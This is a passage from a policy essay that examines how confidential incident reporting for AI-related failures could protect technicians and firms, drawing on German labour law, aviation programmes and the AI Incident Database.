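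An agreement of this kind cannot bind a court. In a 2023 case before Germany's Federal Labour Court, an employer used video from a factory gate to argue that a worker had left before a shift he was paid for. The court held that an employer and a works council cannot stop judges from considering evidence that the law otherwise allows. The case concerned deliberate misconduct, which a conditional scheme would not protect anyway. But a court could still consider logs that a works agreement bars the employer from using against a technician.

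### Would the protection hold?

Employers need the raw logs to run their systems, so the retailer's manager may know who approved the deletion before any investigator arrives. Replacing names with code numbers and recording everyone who looks up a name would discourage casual searches, but a manager who worked the same shift may not need to search. In practice, the scheme has to control what the manager does with the knowledge. That is hard to enforce if the firm dismisses the technician three months later and calls it a reorganisation. A law could require the employer to prove an unrelated reason for any dismissal within, say, a year of a protected report.

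Anonymity is weaker still in a small team. If four technicians share a rota, the time of an approval identifies which of them gave it. A larger team would not by itself solve the problem, because Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can recover sensitive information even from data that a company has pseudonymised. Pooling reports from many small firms would hide the technician from outsiders, including future employers, but not from the manager. For these firms, the ban on using the log for discipline matters more than keeping the technician's name secret.

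Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies can copy aviation's voluntary programmes, partly because the FAA runs some of them with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. This is a serious obstacle at the companies that build models, but less so at some of the firms that use them, since hospitals, public offices and airlines often have unions. In Germany, a workplace with as few as five permanent employees can elect a works council. Where staff have no representative at all, an employer's promise depends on its willingness to keep it, so protection would have to come from legislation, as it did in Denmark.

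Legislation is also the best protection against a court overriding the promise, but even statutes usually make exceptions for crimes. The outside investigator should therefore tell the technician, before the interview, which uses of their account the law prevents and which it allows. Some people will then say less, but leaving out the exceptions would be worse, because a technician who discovered them in court would warn colleagues not to talk.

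Protection could also shelter careless firms. Wei and Heim warn that companies may gain too much influence over AI regulators if those regulators copy the FAA's close relationship with airlines. They also describe how car makers exploited unclear American rules on which safety-defect documents they had to hand over. The makers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the faults officials had raised. A retailer could similarly move embarrassing facts into the learning copy, so the rules should list what the enforcement copy must contain.

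Companies already disclose very little about AI incidents. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports. Only 48 had a recorded public response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or the organisation using the system. Even after the database's editors began asking for responses, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents received one. Confidential reporting would therefore deprive the public of little information that it now receives. The study did not test whether companies would say more if the law protected them, and some may stay silent because doing so does them no harm.

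The technician and the retailer need not receive the same protection. The technician's protection would depend on a prompt and honest account, while the retailer's reduced penalty would also depend on correcting the note, speeding up the backup and telling customers the facts about their lost orders. If another database disappears a year later because the backup still takes 40 minutes, the retailer should pay the full penalty, even if the technician on duty reports it within the hour.
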